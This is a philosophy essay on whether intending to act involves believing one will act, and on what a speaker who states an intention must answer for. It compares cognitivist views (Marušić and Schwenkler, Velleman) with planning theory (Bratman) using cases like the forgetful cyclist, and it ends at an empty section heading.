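# Whether Stated Intentions Are Beliefs an Agent Is Answerable For

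## Stating an intention and answering for it

A speaker can use the sentence "I will be at the meeting on Tuesday" in at least three ways. She may be expressing an intention by telling a colleague what she has decided. She may be predicting that she will be there because her manager has taken her to every such meeting this year. Or she may be making a promise, which gives the colleague a claim on her, so that he can complain if she stays away and can also release her from the promise. Philosophers of action have argued for nearly seventy years about how expressing an intention differs from making a prediction, and in particular about whether a person who has decided to do something thereby believes that she will do it. The answer affects, among other things, what other people may fairly ask of her before and after Tuesday.

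Predictions and expressions of intention can use the same words, so grammar does not distinguish them. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, the source of most of the modern debate, distinguishes them by how the speaker would justify what she said. If the colleague asks "Why?", a speaker who is predicting gives evidence, such as that her manager always takes her, while a speaker who is expressing an intention says what makes going seem worthwhile, such as that the meeting will vote on her budget. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* turns this into a rule: a first-person statement about a future action expresses an intention if the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for a reason for acting, applies to it. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, points out that someone can also back up an expression of intention with "Because I always do what I want",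 which looks like evidence. But it is evidence only if we assume that she already intends to act, so the distinction still holds.

(Anscombe herself used "prediction" more broadly, for orders and expressions of intention as well, and called the evidence-based kind an "estimate of the future". The narrow sense is handier, and Speaks uses it too.)

"I will be there" also differs a little from "I intend to be there". Marušić and Schwenkler (2018) observe in *Intending is Believing* that someone who says he intends to go to a party typically leaves open that he may not make it, or may yet stay at home. If he says "I will go", he conveys that he has settled the question.

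### Three forms of intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) divides the subject into intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. For example, a person may intend to finish an article by the end of the month, she may be typing with the further intention of writing its opening sentence, and she may be typing intentionally rather than leaning on the keyboard by accident. The entry treats explaining what unites the three as the field's main task because, as Anscombe remarked, the word "intention" does not seem to be ambiguous. Speaks contrasts it with "bank", which is ambiguous.

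Someone who says "I will be there on Tuesday" is stating an intention for the future. If a person is already typing, an observer can ask what she is doing it for, but on Monday there may be no action to ask about, only the plan and the sentence. Donald Davidson came to see this as a problem for his 1963 theory, which held that to describe the intention with which someone acts is only to redescribe her action in terms of her desires and beliefs. Someone can intend to write a book review before she has opened the book, when there is no action to redescribe. Most philosophers since have followed the later Davidson and treated intention for the future as a state of mind in its own right, which allows them to ask whether that state is a belief.

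Michael Thompson argues instead that someone who intends to do something is already in progress towards doing it, however faintly. People do say "Kieran is visiting the zoo next Thursday" before Kieran has taken a single step. If Thompson is right, intention may not be a mental state at all. But his view has trouble with more complicated plans. A diner who intends to have a drink or a dessert but not both is not obviously in progress towards doing anything in particular, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the theory incomplete until it can handle such cases.

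### Two kinds of reasoning, three views of intention

Marušić and Schwenkler describe a man called Daniel who has been invited to a wedding. A friend who would like to share a hotel room asks whether he will be there. Daniel works out his answer by considering whether he would enjoy the wedding, whether he is obliged to go, what the journey costs and whether he has other plans that day. This is practical reasoning, which settles what to do based on what makes an action worth doing.

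To add to their example, suppose that Daniel never replies and the friend has to book anyway. She recalls that he skipped three of the last four weddings and takes a single room. Her reasoning is theoretical, meaning that it uses evidence to settle what is or will be the case. Both she and Daniel have answered the question "Will Daniel be at the wedding?"

Practical and theoretical reasoning differ in their purpose, not their subject matter. Daniel will want evidence about whether there is a train, but he uses it to decide whether to go, not to predict whether he will. Conversely, a person can reason purely theoretically about what it would be best to do and end up with only an opinion about it. Marušić and Schwenkler agree with Anscombe that reasoning about what one ought to do is no more a special kind of reasoning than reasoning about mince pies. Practical reasoning also doesn't require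 conscious deliberation. If Daniel says "Of course I'm coming" on the spot, his friend can still ask him what the point of going is, and he can have an answer. Some philosophers see less of a contrast. David Velleman held that practical reasoning is a kind of theoretical reasoning, and *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason* also pursues a reduction in that direction, while conceding that its prospects may look bleak.

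Cognitivism about intention (unrelated to cognitivism about moral judgments) is the family of views on which intending to do something is, includes or entails believing that one will do it. On these views, if Daniel has decided to go, he believes that he will.

*Strong cognitivism* is the view that Daniel's intention simply is a belief that he will go, held on the basis of practical reasoning. Marušić and Schwenkler, who defend this view, call such a belief a practical belief and the friend's a theoretical one.

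*Weak cognitivism* is the view that Daniel cannot intend to go without believing that he will, although the intention and the belief are not the same thing. The belief may be part of the intention, or it may be necessary for the intention without being part of it, as Clark argues in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*. Clark compares this to the way a planet must orbit a star, although the star is not part of the planet.

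*Non-cognitivism about intention* is the view that Daniel can intend to go without believing that he will. He may know that he often oversleeps and still have decided to go. Non-cognitivists usually class intention with practical attitudes such as desire, but add that it involves a commitment that desire lacks.

If strong cognitivism is true, then intending to do something entails believing that one will do it, so a single clear case of intention without that belief would refute both the strong and the weak view. The usual candidate is a cyclist who plans to stop at a bookshop and knows that he may well forget. For this reason, Levy's *Why Cognitivism?* (2018) targets only the claim of entailment. Levy concludes that nobody has given adequate grounds for the claim and that we should withhold judgment, not that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the slogan "intention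 is belief" is misleading, because even defenders of strong cognitivism require something more than belief. Marušić and Schwenkler require that the belief be based on practical reasoning, without which Daniel's belief would be a mere forecast.

These positions developed over about thirty years. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Stuart Hampshire's *Thought and Action* (1959) both tied acting intentionally to knowing what one is doing. H. P. Grice's "Intention and Uncertainty" (1971) and Gilbert Harman's "Practical Reasoning" (1976) held that intending entails believing. Davidson's "Intending" (1978) denied this, as did Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which set out the planning theory, an account of intentions as elements of partial plans. Velleman's *Practical Reflection* (1989) treated intentions as beliefs of a special kind. Anscombe is hard to classify because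 she may have thought that intention and belief correspond to two radically different kinds of knowledge, in which case her view fits none of these three positions.

### What a speaker may have to answer for

Suppose that Tuesday comes and the speaker is not at the meeting. People will say that she has something to answer for, a phrase that covers two different relations. *Answerability* is being open to a fair request for one's reasons for an attitude or an action. *Accountability* is being open to blame, claims or sanctions for what one did or failed to do. A colleague who asks her on Monday why she is going treats her as answerable without blaming her. If he insists on Wednesday that she apologise and redo the vote, he is holding her accountable. Either can occur without the other. A small child can often say why she hit her brother and still be too young for sanctions, and a firm may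 owe compensation for a late delivery that no one there decided on.

The colleague might put four different questions to her:

- Why are you going? (the reasons for the plan)
- Do you mean it? (the sincerity of the statement)
- What makes you think you will get there? (the grounds for expecting it to come true)
- Why weren't you there? (carrying it out)

Anscombe's book already contains the basis for most of this list. She holds that reasons for acting justify an expression of intention, whereas evidence justifies an estimate of the future. She also distinguishes two ways "I will" can turn out false, either because the speaker was lying or because the speaker meant it but didn't do it.

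A speaker who states an intention to attend can fairly be asked for her reasons, even if they are bad or she answers "No particular reason". The question would not be fair in the same sense if she were only predicting that she would attend, because she would have no plan to defend. It is harder to say what can count as a reason for the *intention*, as distinct from the action, as when someone is offered money merely for intending to drink a toxin.

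A speaker who says "I will be there" to get a colleague off the phone, with no plan to go, is insincere, even if she later changes her mind and turns up. But a sincere speaker may also lack the intention she states. The philosopher Sarah Paul describes Anna, who weighs what an affair is doing to her reputation and her children and decides to end it, although her motives for staying are so strong that she will never even try. Paul is inclined to say that Anna made the decision but never really intended to end the affair. Clark adds that Anna does believe she will end it. If Anna tells a friend "I am going to break it off", she is not lying. She is wrong about what she will do and, if Paul is right, about what she intends. So a listener who knows that a speaker is sincere cannot yet conclude that she intends to do what she says.

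The dispute over belief bears most directly on the demand for grounds. Everyone agrees that a person who makes a prediction needs evidence for it. In an imaginary conversation by Grice, which Levy reprints, a speaker says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday. The listener tells him he will enjoy it, and only then does he mention that the police plan to question him that afternoon and that he may be in prison by the evening. The listener objects that he should have said at the outset that he would go if he could. The objection seems fair, and it does not concern his reasons for liking concerts or his honesty about wanting to go.

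It is less clear what the protest is aimed at. If an intention is a belief, one might expect it to need evidence as other beliefs do, yet people do not normally collect evidence about themselves before making up their minds. Grice complained that if decisions produced beliefs without such evidence, they would be cases of "licensed wishful thinking". Marušić and Schwenkler reply that evidence is the wrong sort of support to demand for a practical belief. Davidson, who denied that intentions are beliefs, suggested that it may be the *saying* of "I will do it", and not the intention, that implies belief. If so, the man with the concert ticket might owe his listener grounds for the statement but not for the intention. Whether a speaker must produce evidence therefore depends not only on whether the intention is a belief, but also on what kind of belief it is supposed to be and whether the listener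 is challenging the state of mind or the words.

Anscombe argues that a speaker who states an intention cannot deny that her remark was about the future. Suppose someone says "I'm just going to get up" and stays in bed. If a friend later asks "Why didn't you get up?", it would be absurd to reply that the remark was not about any future happening. The friend's question is reasonable, but the right answer depends on how the speaker used the sentence. If she was predicting, she made a mistake, and she can explain why the evidence was misleading. If she was expressing an intention, she may say that something prevented her or that she changed her mind for a good reason, and often that is enough. If she was promising, a good reason for preferring to stay in bed does not release her, because only the person she promised can do that.

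These questions, except perhaps the one about sincerity, presuppose that the reasoning behind the statement still guides the agent on Tuesday. *Persistent practical reasoning* is the capacity to keep a decision over time, act on it when the time comes, and revise it for reasons. Bratman's theory builds something like it into the idea of a plan. According to *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later essays, a plan once adopted governs what the planner does next, and she needs a special reason to give it up. An agent without this capacity is a hard case for every account. She might say "I will be there" on Monday, with good reasons and no intent to deceive, and have nothing left of the decision by Tuesday. On a strong cognitivist account, her statement then expressed a practical belief that no one is in a position to make true. On a planning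 theory, it expressed a plan that controls no later conduct, so it hardly counts as one. And a colleague who asks on Wednesday why she stayed away may be asking someone who no longer has, and cannot recover, her reasons for having meant to come.

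## A student says "I am going to fail this exam": the case for counting intentions as beliefs

Anscombe uses "I am going to fail this exam" as an example of a sentence that can express either a prediction or an intention. Most students who say it have not done the reading and are predicting that they will fail. But Marušić and Schwenkler ask us to imagine a student who has decided to fail, perhaps to impress someone she likes. On their view, she believes that she is going to fail, just as the student who skipped the reading does, and the two beliefs differ only in their grounds.

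The grounds for a prediction and for an intention can even look alike. Suppose an exam is absurdly hard. One student takes this as a sign that she will fail, and another takes it as a reason to fail on purpose, to prove a point about the exam. If a friend asks "Why are you going to fail?", both may answer "Because it's absurdly hard". The friend can't tell from this answer whether a student is predicting that she will fail or intending to. He has to know whether she thinks the difficulty makes failing likely or worthwhile.

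The two students also respond differently to evidence against their beliefs. Suppose both learn that the examiners have lowered the pass mark and that almost everyone will pass. The student who was predicting failure has to revise her belief, but the student who intends to fail can leave more questions blank. According to Marušić and Schwenkler, evidence that an action will be difficult may lead an agent to look for ways around the difficulty or to decide that the action is not worth the trouble, and both are practical responses. Only evidence that she cannot do it forces her to weaken or drop the belief, as a forecaster would.

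### Can a belief rest on anything but evidence?

The obvious objection to counting the student's intention as a belief is that beliefs, as Bernard Williams put it, aim at truth. If the student intends to fail in order to impress someone, the fact that failing would impress that person might show that failing is a good idea, but it is hard to see how it could show that the student will fail.

Marušić and Schwenkler answer with a distinction they take from David Velleman. For Velleman, believing a proposition means accepting it while aiming to accept only what is true. A person can pursue that aim by accepting a proposition to reflect the truth, which requires evidence, or by accepting it to create the truth. The student who has not done the reading is trying to reflect a truth about Thursday's exam. The student who wants to fail accepts that she will fail and then makes it true. Both are committed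 to the truth of what they accept. Someone who only imagines failing, or assumes it for the sake of argument, has no such commitment and makes no mistake if she passes.

This does not license people to believe whatever they would find pleasant. The prospect of sleeping better is not the right kind of reason for a student to think she is going to pass. The action has to look worthwhile, not the belief. The action also has to be up to her, so she can decide that she will fail but not that her rival will. A belief is not practical just because holding it makes it come true. Clark, who draws nearly the same distinction, mentions a patient who believes he will recover because he is counting on the placebo effect of that belief. The patient is still trying to work out what will happen, and has included his own belief among the causes.

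The reply shows that a belief can be practical without contradiction, at least if Velleman is right about what believing is, but not that we have to call a decision to fail the exam a "belief". A non-cognitivist could agree with everything said so far about the two students, call the first student's state a belief and the second's an intention, and ask what disagreement is left.

Marušić and Schwenkler accept that the dispute with Michael Bratman, at least, may be partly verbal, but they think this counts in their favour. Bratman denies that intending entails believing, yet he holds that a rational person's intentions and beliefs must fit into one consistent model of her future. Marušić and Schwenkler contrast this with imagination, which is not answerable to the truth, so someone can imagine that it is raining while believing that it is sunny without being irrational. They infer that if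 it *is* irrational to intend to fail while believing that one will pass, then intention must be answerable to the truth in the same way as belief.

The inference is not conclusive. A plan that conflicts with the planner's beliefs is a bad plan because, given those beliefs, it will not work, and that seems enough to explain why she should not have it. Bratman derives the requirement from the value of governing one's own life. But the comparison still gives him reason to explain why the requirement concerns what will *happen*, and not just what would be good.

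### Daniel looks at the wedding, not at himself

The first of the two main arguments starts from Daniel, whose friend wants to know whether he will be at the wedding. It goes roughly like this:

1. The friend is asking whether something will happen, so to have a settled answer is to have a belief about the future.
2. Daniel normally reaches his answer by considering whether to go, and not how often he turns up to weddings.
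3. By the same reasoning, he forms the intention to go.
4. The simplest explanation of how one piece of reasoning yields both the belief and the intention is that they are the same state.

Following Richard Moran, Marušić and Schwenkler say that the question whether Daniel *will* go is "transparent" to the question whether *to* go, meaning that he answers the first by answering the second. They claim only that this is ordinarily so. A man who expects to change his mind, or thinks the trains may not run, will treat the two questions separately.

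Sarah Paul denies that step 3 is enough to give Daniel a belief. On her account, he decides to go and then infers from his decision that he will go. How good this inference is depends on his evidence that he tends to do what he decides to do. He may make it too quickly to notice, just as people who put a kettle on do not notice themselves inferring that the water will boil.

This account explains why a person with a long record of abandoned plans should be less confident about the next one, even if she has excellent reasons for it. But it implies that Daniel would be ignoring relevant evidence if he answered his friend based only on his thoughts about the wedding. Marušić and Schwenkler find this hard to accept, since everyone answers such questions this way all the time. On their view, he has nothing to infer, because he already had the belief when he made the decision.

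The objection that inference from one's own motives gives the wrong sort of belief is a serious problem for H. P. Grice but not for Paul. Clark describes an employee who badly wants to tell off his boss, knows that he has little self-control, and infers that sooner or later he will do it. The employee expects to do it but doesn't intend to. Grice held that intending *consists* partly in such an inference. Paul treats the intention as complete before any inference takes place, so she can say that the employee lacks the intention and is only predicting what he will do.

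A non-cognitivist might instead reject the first step and say that Daniel settles the question of "what to do", which is not about the future. Clark doubts that there is any such question, because Clark sees only two things "what to do" could mean. If it means what Daniel ought to do, he could have answered it weeks before making up his mind. If it means what he will do, then he does have a belief about the future.

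Even if Clark is right, transparency favours strong cognitivism only slightly. Clark defends only the weak view. Marušić and Schwenkler concede that the belief could be part of the intention, or that a rational requirement could link the two, and that either would explain how Daniel answers his friend. They argue that the intention is the belief because this explains his answer with fewer assumptions.

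### One sentence for two states

The second argument is about how people express their intentions. People ordinarily express an intention the same way they express a belief, by asserting something, in this case that they will do what they intend. Marušić and Schwenkler say that belief and intention "share a face", and they take this as evidence that the two are a single state.

"I intend to, but I might not" sounds odd, which seems to support the argument. In Grice's example, a man says he intends to go to a concert, then reveals that he may be in prison by Tuesday evening, and his listener protests. If intending to do something includes believing that one will do it, the protest makes sense, because the man has taken back part of what he said.

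But strong cognitivists cannot easily rely on this example, because Marušić and Schwenkler themselves hold that "I intend to go" typically expresses only a partial intention, just as "I believe it's raining" typically conveys less confidence than "It's raining". The sentence that should sound wrong is "I *will* go, but I might not", and it does.

Davidson suggested that saying "I will do it" implies a belief that one will, but that merely intending to do it does not. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that this leaves unexplained how anyone expresses an intention. If "I will do it" expresses only a belief, then anyone who tries to express the intention ends up expressing a closely related belief instead. This reply seems to attribute a stronger claim to Davidson than he needs. He can say that the sentence expresses the intention, and that by asserting it the speaker also represents herself as believing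 that she will do it.

Levy develops that thought in *Why Cognitivism?* and also makes a more radical suggestion, that expressions of intention may not be assertions at all. Someone who says "I have a splitting headache" may be expressing the headache, as a groan would, rather than reporting it. "I am going to fail this exam" might express a decision in the same way. Levy adds that people use such sentences to express other attitudes too. An unprepared student may say "I'm going to pass the exam" to keep his spirits up, and a five-year-old may announce that she is going to be prime minister, but nobody concludes from this that hoping or wishing is a kind of believing. A cognitivist can fairly respond that these uses are marginal, whereas stating intentions is one of the main uses of such sentences. Levy grants this and claims only that the headache model is a live option that cognitivists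 have not ruled out.

The more cautious suggestion is that "I will" implies belief only by conversational implicature, Grice's term for what a remark implies beyond its meaning. Levy tests this by adapting a puzzle of G. E. Moore's. It is absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it is", and just as absurd to *think* it. So if intending included believing, it should be absurd both to say "I am going to do it, but I don't believe I will" and to be in the state of mind the sentence describes. Levy doubts that this state of mind is absurd, citing Anscombe's example of a man who is as certain as he can be that he will break down under torture, but is determined not to. Cognitivists may reply that this man intends only to try, and Levy doesn't claim to have refuted them. He thinks it is enough that the case is unclear, because Moore's original sentence isn't unclear in this way.

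A speaker can also cancel an implicature, but Levy's evidence on this point is weaker. He admits that "I am going to scale this mountain but I don't believe I'll make it" may sound wrong, and he suggests that listeners mishear it as one of Moore's absurdities. So he switches to "I intend to scale this mountain, but I suspect I might not make it", which does sound fine. But Marušić and Schwenkler also predict that it will, so the example doesn't support his view over theirs.

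Lennertz (2023) argues in *Uncertainty and Intention* that a speaker can cancel the suggestion of an intention but not the belief. Suppose you and your roommate are out of eggs and you say "I will go to the store today". Your roommate gathers that you intend to go. But if you add that Sandy will drag you there as she always does, however hard you resist, you no longer suggest that you intend to go. The same is true if you are a predictable sleepwalker explaining where you will go during your nap. In both cases, you can't disown the belief that you will go without taking back the sentence. Lennertz concludes that the sentence directly expresses a belief, and that the listener infers the intention from the circumstances.

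This counts against Levy's version of the implicature theory, though it is less clear whether it counts for or against strong cognitivism. If you express the belief and the intention in such different ways, they may well be two states. But a strong cognitivist can say that the roommate learns about only one state. On this view, he hears that you believe you will go, and infers from the missing eggs that you believe it for practical reasons.

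Lennertz's main example is harder for Marušić and Schwenkler. On a busy day you say "I will *probably* go to the store today". You have not said that you believe you will go, yet you seem to have something like an intention, since it would now be a mistake to lend someone your car for the whole day if you need it to get there. Lennertz says this is either an ordinary intention without the belief or a partial intention that does not commit you to going. The second answer is the natural one for Marušić and Schwenkler, who already allow for partial intentions. But they also say that commitment is what separates intentions from desires, so they would have to explain what a person who will "probably" go is committed to.

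### Deciding to fail and writing the right answers

Both arguments, and a third based on how people plan around their intentions, are inferences to the best explanation. Schwenkler therefore acknowledges in *Intention as Belief* that each argument could be good and it would still be reasonable to give up strong cognitivism if other considerations counted against it.

In *Strong cognitivist weaknesses*, Hauthaler (2023) argues that strong cognitivism, though simple, fails to account for various features of intention and of how people express it, and that it also faces a dilemma and a counterexample. In his view, these problems undermine its claim to be the best explanation and favour alternatives. A simpler explanation is better only if it explains the same things, so if he is right about the features it leaves out, strong cognitivism's simplicity does not make it the better theory.

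Clark objects that someone can have the practical belief without the intention. Suppose the student sincerely says that she will fail on purpose, but she is too conscientious to do it and will write the right answers. She is like Anna, who believes that she will end her affair although the action, as Clark puts it, has not "taken root" in her. Clark takes an intention to be a state in which someone really is going to do something, accompanied by a practical belief.

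Schwenkler has a counterexample to the claim that intending to do something requires that you really be going to do it, at least in the ordinary sense of those words. Suppose you decide to drive to the beach, not knowing that the only bridge has long been closed. You certainly intend to go, but someone who knows about the bridge cannot say that you are going to go, only that you think so.

Schwenkler answers that Anna does not strongly believe she will end the affair. People show how strongly they believe something by what they will stake on it. A fan who says his team is sure to win but won't bet on it believes it only weakly, whatever he tells himself. If Anna buys expensive tickets for a getaway with her lover, her belief that she would leave him was weak too, exactly as weak as her intention.

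Clark anticipated this kind of answer. Anna shows no sign of uncertainty, and her friends would be amazed at what she is capable of *believing*. He compares her with a man who says he wants to be a lawyer but skips his law classes and plays the guitar all day. We doubt that he wants to be a lawyer, but not that he believes he wants to. The disagreement is about whether sincere and unhesitating conviction is enough for belief or whether a believer must also be ready to act. A strong cognitivist has to say that belief requires readiness to act, which is defensible but is a further commitment that was not apparent in the simple theory.

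### Velleman's self-fulfilling expectations

Velleman supplied the distinction between reflecting and creating the truth, but his own theory is that intentions are self-fulfilling expectations. People want to know what they are doing, and this desire inclines them to do what they already expect to do. Once a man believes he is going to take a walk, he has a new motive for walking, since staying at home would leave him puzzled by his own behaviour.

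This lets Velleman answer the demand for evidence differently from Marušić and Schwenkler. The man lacks adequate evidence that he will take a walk until he forms the belief that he will. But as soon as he forms it, he is aware of it and knows that he is inclined to act on it. So he may, as Velleman puts it, "jump to the conclusion", because believing it gives him the evidence for it. Marušić and Schwenkler think that a practical belief doesn't need this kind of evidence, either before or after it is formed. Kietzmann (2019) also rejects Velleman's solution, and argues that both sides have overlooked that the beliefs involved in intention are first-personal, which sets them apart from ordinary beliefs that need evidence.

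Bratman objected that Velleman's theory makes too many beliefs motivating. A student who merely *predicts* that she will fail also has an expectation about her own conduct, and she presumably also wants to understand what she does. If that desire pushes people towards whatever they expect of themselves, it should push her towards failing, even though she very much wants to pass. Velleman can deny that her prediction is an intention, because she did not adopt it out of a desire for it to come true. But his theory still implies that she is pushed towards failing, and that does not seem to happen. Students who expect to fail do not usually feel drawn to the wrong answers for the sake of self-knowledge.

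Marušić and Schwenkler avoid the problem because they never say that expecting something moves people to do it. They think a belief is an intention because of the reasoning behind it, so someone can predict failure without being motivated to fail. But their account explains less than Velleman's, which includes a mechanism by which the man's expectation gets him out of his chair. They observe only that belief is not purely intellectual, and that a person who really believes, on practical grounds, that she will do something will thereby be ready to do it.

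### What the student vouches for

Suppose the student tells her study partner "I am going to fail on Thursday". If strong cognitivism is right, this is a full assertion, and she vouches for its truth as she would if she told him the time of the exam. If she panics on Thursday and passes, what she said was false, and she can't defend herself by saying she was only describing her plans.

Clark points out that we don't call intentions false. If someone intends to sleep in the parlour and ends up in the attic, we call his intention unfulfilled, just as we would call a mere preference for the parlour unfulfilled. Schwenkler replies that we readily say the person was mistaken in thinking he would sleep there, and that his statement was false if he made one. Calling something false usually suggests that one has evidence against it, and evidence doesn't normally bear on a decision. As Anscombe noted,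 the way to contradict a person who says he is going to bed at midnight is to say "You won't, for I am going to stop you", not to remind him of his record.

Davidson and Levy can agree that the student vouches for what she *says*. Velleman had asked why anyone should plan on his being in Chicago on Tuesday if he was agnostic about it. Levy answers that other people plan on it because he tells them, not because he intends it. Levy and the strong cognitivist disagree about a student who makes the same decision and tells nobody. If she then passes, the strong cognitivist has to say that she was wrong about the future, just as if she had predicted that she would fail. Levy can say that she may have made no mistake and merely failed to do what she had decided.

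Strong cognitivism has an awkward consequence for the student who does speak. Her partner wants to know whether she will really fail, perhaps because the teacher marks on a curve. When he asks why he should believe it, she can tell him what is good about failing. That is her whole basis for the belief, and it may be a good one, but it is not much use to him because he is not the one who will make the belief true. He has to rely on her word and on what he knows of her, so she is vouching for something to a listener who cannot share her grounds for it.

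## A cyclist who may forget the bookshop: intending without believing

Michael Bratman sometimes means to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he knows that once he gets on his bicycle he tends to go into "automatic pilot" and ride the usual route. In a passage from his 1987 book that Clark quotes, he says that if he thought about whether he would stop, he would be agnostic, because he may well forget. His plan doesn't conflict with his beliefs, since he doesn't believe that he will ride past the shop. Yet he seems to have decided to stop, and if so, he intends to do something without believing that he will do it.

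Two other well-known cases involve different doubts. Donald Davidson describes a man who presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten carbon copies. The man can't tell whether the pressure reaches the bottom sheet, and knows only that he is trying. If all ten copies come out, he made them intentionally. His doubt concerns what he is doing now, so the case challenges the idea that people at least know what they are doing while they do it. Alfred Mele describes a basketball player who intends to sink a free throw but thinks there is a good chance he will miss. He won't forget to shoot or change his mind, but he doubts his skill.

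Michael Thompson's view of action suggests a reply to Davidson. Someone can be crossing a road even if a car is about to stop her halfway, so the writer may know that he *is making* ten copies without knowing that he will *have made* them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this strategy is harder to apply to intentions for the future. The cyclist hasn't set off yet, and he doubts whether he will stop at the bookshop at all.

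### What an intention does in a plan

Bratman's planning theory explains how the cyclist can have an intention without the belief. Suppose he decides at lunch to stop at the shop that evening. He now treats the choice between going today and going on Saturday as settled, and he won't reopen it without some reason. If a colleague suggests a drink at half past five and the shop closes at six, he turns the drink down because it conflicts with his plan, without weighing drinks against books again. He also starts to think about means, such as which way to ride and whether he has enough money. Plans are usually partial, so he can decide later which edition to buy.

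Alonso (2020), in *Planning on a Prior Intention*, divides the commitment Bratman has in mind into two parts. The first concerns action, in that the cyclist will normally at least try to stop if the intention lasts until the time comes. The second concerns reasoning and covers the effects just described. Even a strong desire need not involve either. A person can rationally want a cigarette because it is pleasant and also want not to have one because it is unhealthy, but she can't rationally intend both to smoke it and not to.

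The theory also separates intending from judging that an action is best, which Davidson's later account did not do. Suppose two bookshops are equally good. The cyclist can still choose one without thinking it better. Nor can intending to visit a shop be the same as judging it *no worse* than the alternatives, because he judges that of both shops and would then intend to visit both, even if he knew he had time for only one.

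Bratman thinks people need such a state because we can't always deliberate well at the moment of action, and because long projects require us to coordinate with our later selves and with other people. He argued in 1987 that intentions meet these needs most reliably if they are consistent with each other and with our beliefs, if we intend the means we consider necessary, and if we don't reconsider too easily. One might object that a habit can be worth having even if acting on it is sometimes irrational, much as a useful rule can give bad results in a particular case. Bratman has since argued that consistency and coherence also matter because they are part of governing oneself.

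This account doesn't require the cyclist to believe that he will stop. At lunch he can turn down the drink and work out the route without believing either way about whether he will remember.

### Does planning around a stop require expecting it?

Cognitivists answer that the planning makes no sense without the belief. Marušić and Schwenkler give the example of Petra, who intends to be in Paris in February and therefore arranges to meet friends there and not in New York. This is sensible if she believes she will be in Paris, but puzzling if she regards it as an open question. David Velleman makes the same point about a trip to Chicago that he might forget to take. If he doesn't believe he will go, it is unclear why he should have to buy a ticket he may well waste, or why he shouldn't also book a table at a restaurant near home for that evening.

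Brunero replies to each question in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*. Velleman doesn't have to buy the ticket, because he can give up the trip instead. But he can't rationally keep the intention to go, believe that going requires an intention to buy a ticket, and not intend to buy one. The same is true of a traveller who is sure he will go, since he too may decide that the ticket costs more than the trip is worth.

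A dinner reservation made in case the trip falls through is only a contingency plan. And a requirement of consistency can apply to intentions even if they involve only a belief that success is *likely*, not a belief that one will succeed. Brunero imagines a farmer who grows five kinds of fruit and brings four of them, chosen at random, to market each day. A shopper has a four in five chance of finding apples, so she can reasonably think it likely that she will be able to buy them, and the same goes for each of the other fruits. But if she intends to buy all five while knowing that only four will be there, she is irrational.

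Brunero also points out that people often coordinate without assuming success. If a teammate intends to make a difficult shot, a player who knows this may move into position for the rebound. Alonso objects that this is the wrong kind of case, because getting the rebound doesn't depend on the shot going in. Velleman's question is about plans that depend on the success of an earlier one, such as a plan to attend a basketball game in Chicago, which depends on getting there. For those plans, the planner does seem to need some assumption that the first plan will succeed.

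This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't establish cognitivism either. As Alonso argues, building a further plan on an intention may have different requirements from having the intention. The cyclist can intend to stop at the shop without planning to spend the evening reading the book. If he does plan his evening, Bratman allows him to plan conditionally, to read the book if he has it and watch a film if he doesn't. Alonso thinks he could even plan on having the book without believing that he will have it, since people can *rely* on something in their reasoning without believing it. On either view, the argument from planning applies to his plans for the evening, not to whether he intends to stop.

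### "He only intends to try"

Gilbert Harman defends cognitivism by redescribing the case. On his account, the cyclist intends only to *try* to stop at the bookshop, and he believes that he will try. This helps only if he intends to try *without* also intending to stop. But people often say "I'll try to" to admit that they may not manage something they fully intend to do. In such cases they intend to do something without believing that they will, as the non-cognitivist claims.

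The redescription fits the free-throw shooter better than the cyclist. The shooter knows that he will throw the ball at the basket, but if the cyclist goes on automatic pilot, he will ride home without even trying to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for a similar case, in which a forgetful person means to post some bills. To solve the problem, Harman needs a further belief that the cyclist doesn't clearly have.

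Brunero has a different objection to Harman's description. Suppose the cyclist believes that he will reach the shop only if, at the right moment, he intends to turn left into Bookstore Lane. If he still plans to stop at the shop but doesn't intend to turn, he is making a mistake about means and ends. But if his only end is to *try* to stop, it isn't clear that he is making this mistake, because he needn't regard intending to turn as necessary for trying. He may remember that last week he tried to stop and failed precisely because he had no intention to turn. Harman's description therefore removes a criticism that the cyclist deserves.

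In Velleman's version, "intend" is ambiguous. Sometimes it refers to a plan, whose outcome the agent regards as settled, and sometimes only to a goal he is pursuing. On his view, only plans require belief. Brunero replies that someone who merely has the goal of stopping, and won't adopt the means he thinks necessary, is open to the same criticism.

In *Trying Cognitivism*, Archer defends Harman's approach by adopting a stricter account of trying. On this account, a person tries to do something only if he does everything he believes is necessary for it and correctly believes is entirely up to him. Brunero's other example is a man who wants to lift a heavy log off his porch and thinks he must bend his knees to do it. If bending them is up to him and he doesn't bother, he isn't making a good-faith effort, just as someone who leaves the key in her pocket isn't really trying to start her car.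 So if he intends to try, he must intend to bend his knees, and Archer can explain what is wrong with him if he doesn't intend to.

This works well for the log, but less well for the bicycle. Archer says that something is "entirely up to" a person only if he is confident of overcoming every obstacle to it, and counts forgetfulness as an obstacle. The cyclist is not confident that he will remember to turn, so turning isn't entirely up to him, and trying to turn doesn't require turning. Archer welcomes this result because it makes it easier for the cyclist to count as intending to try. But it also means that the cyclist can intend to try without intending to turn left, which was Brunero's complaint. Archer could say that forming the intention at lunch is up to the cyclist, even if keeping it until the corner isn't, but that would not explain why the cyclist should still have it at the corner.

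Archer has a good answer to anyone who finds it absurd to deny that the cyclist intends to stop. People call spiders insects, but biologists have reasons for using the word more narrowly, and cognitivists may likewise want a narrower use of "intend" than the everyday one. But a narrower use is justified only by what it explains, and the everyday use explains this case better because it identifies the end that the cyclist's means are supposed to serve.

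Bratman himself sometimes says that a person only intends to try, as when she aims at two targets knowing that she can't hit both. If she intended to hit each, her intentions would conflict with what she knows. Hugh McCann complains that this multiplies states that are nearly intentions. Bratman can answer that she has a conflict to avoid, whereas the cyclist's plan to stop doesn't conflict with anything he believes.

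### A partial intention, or a little more confidence

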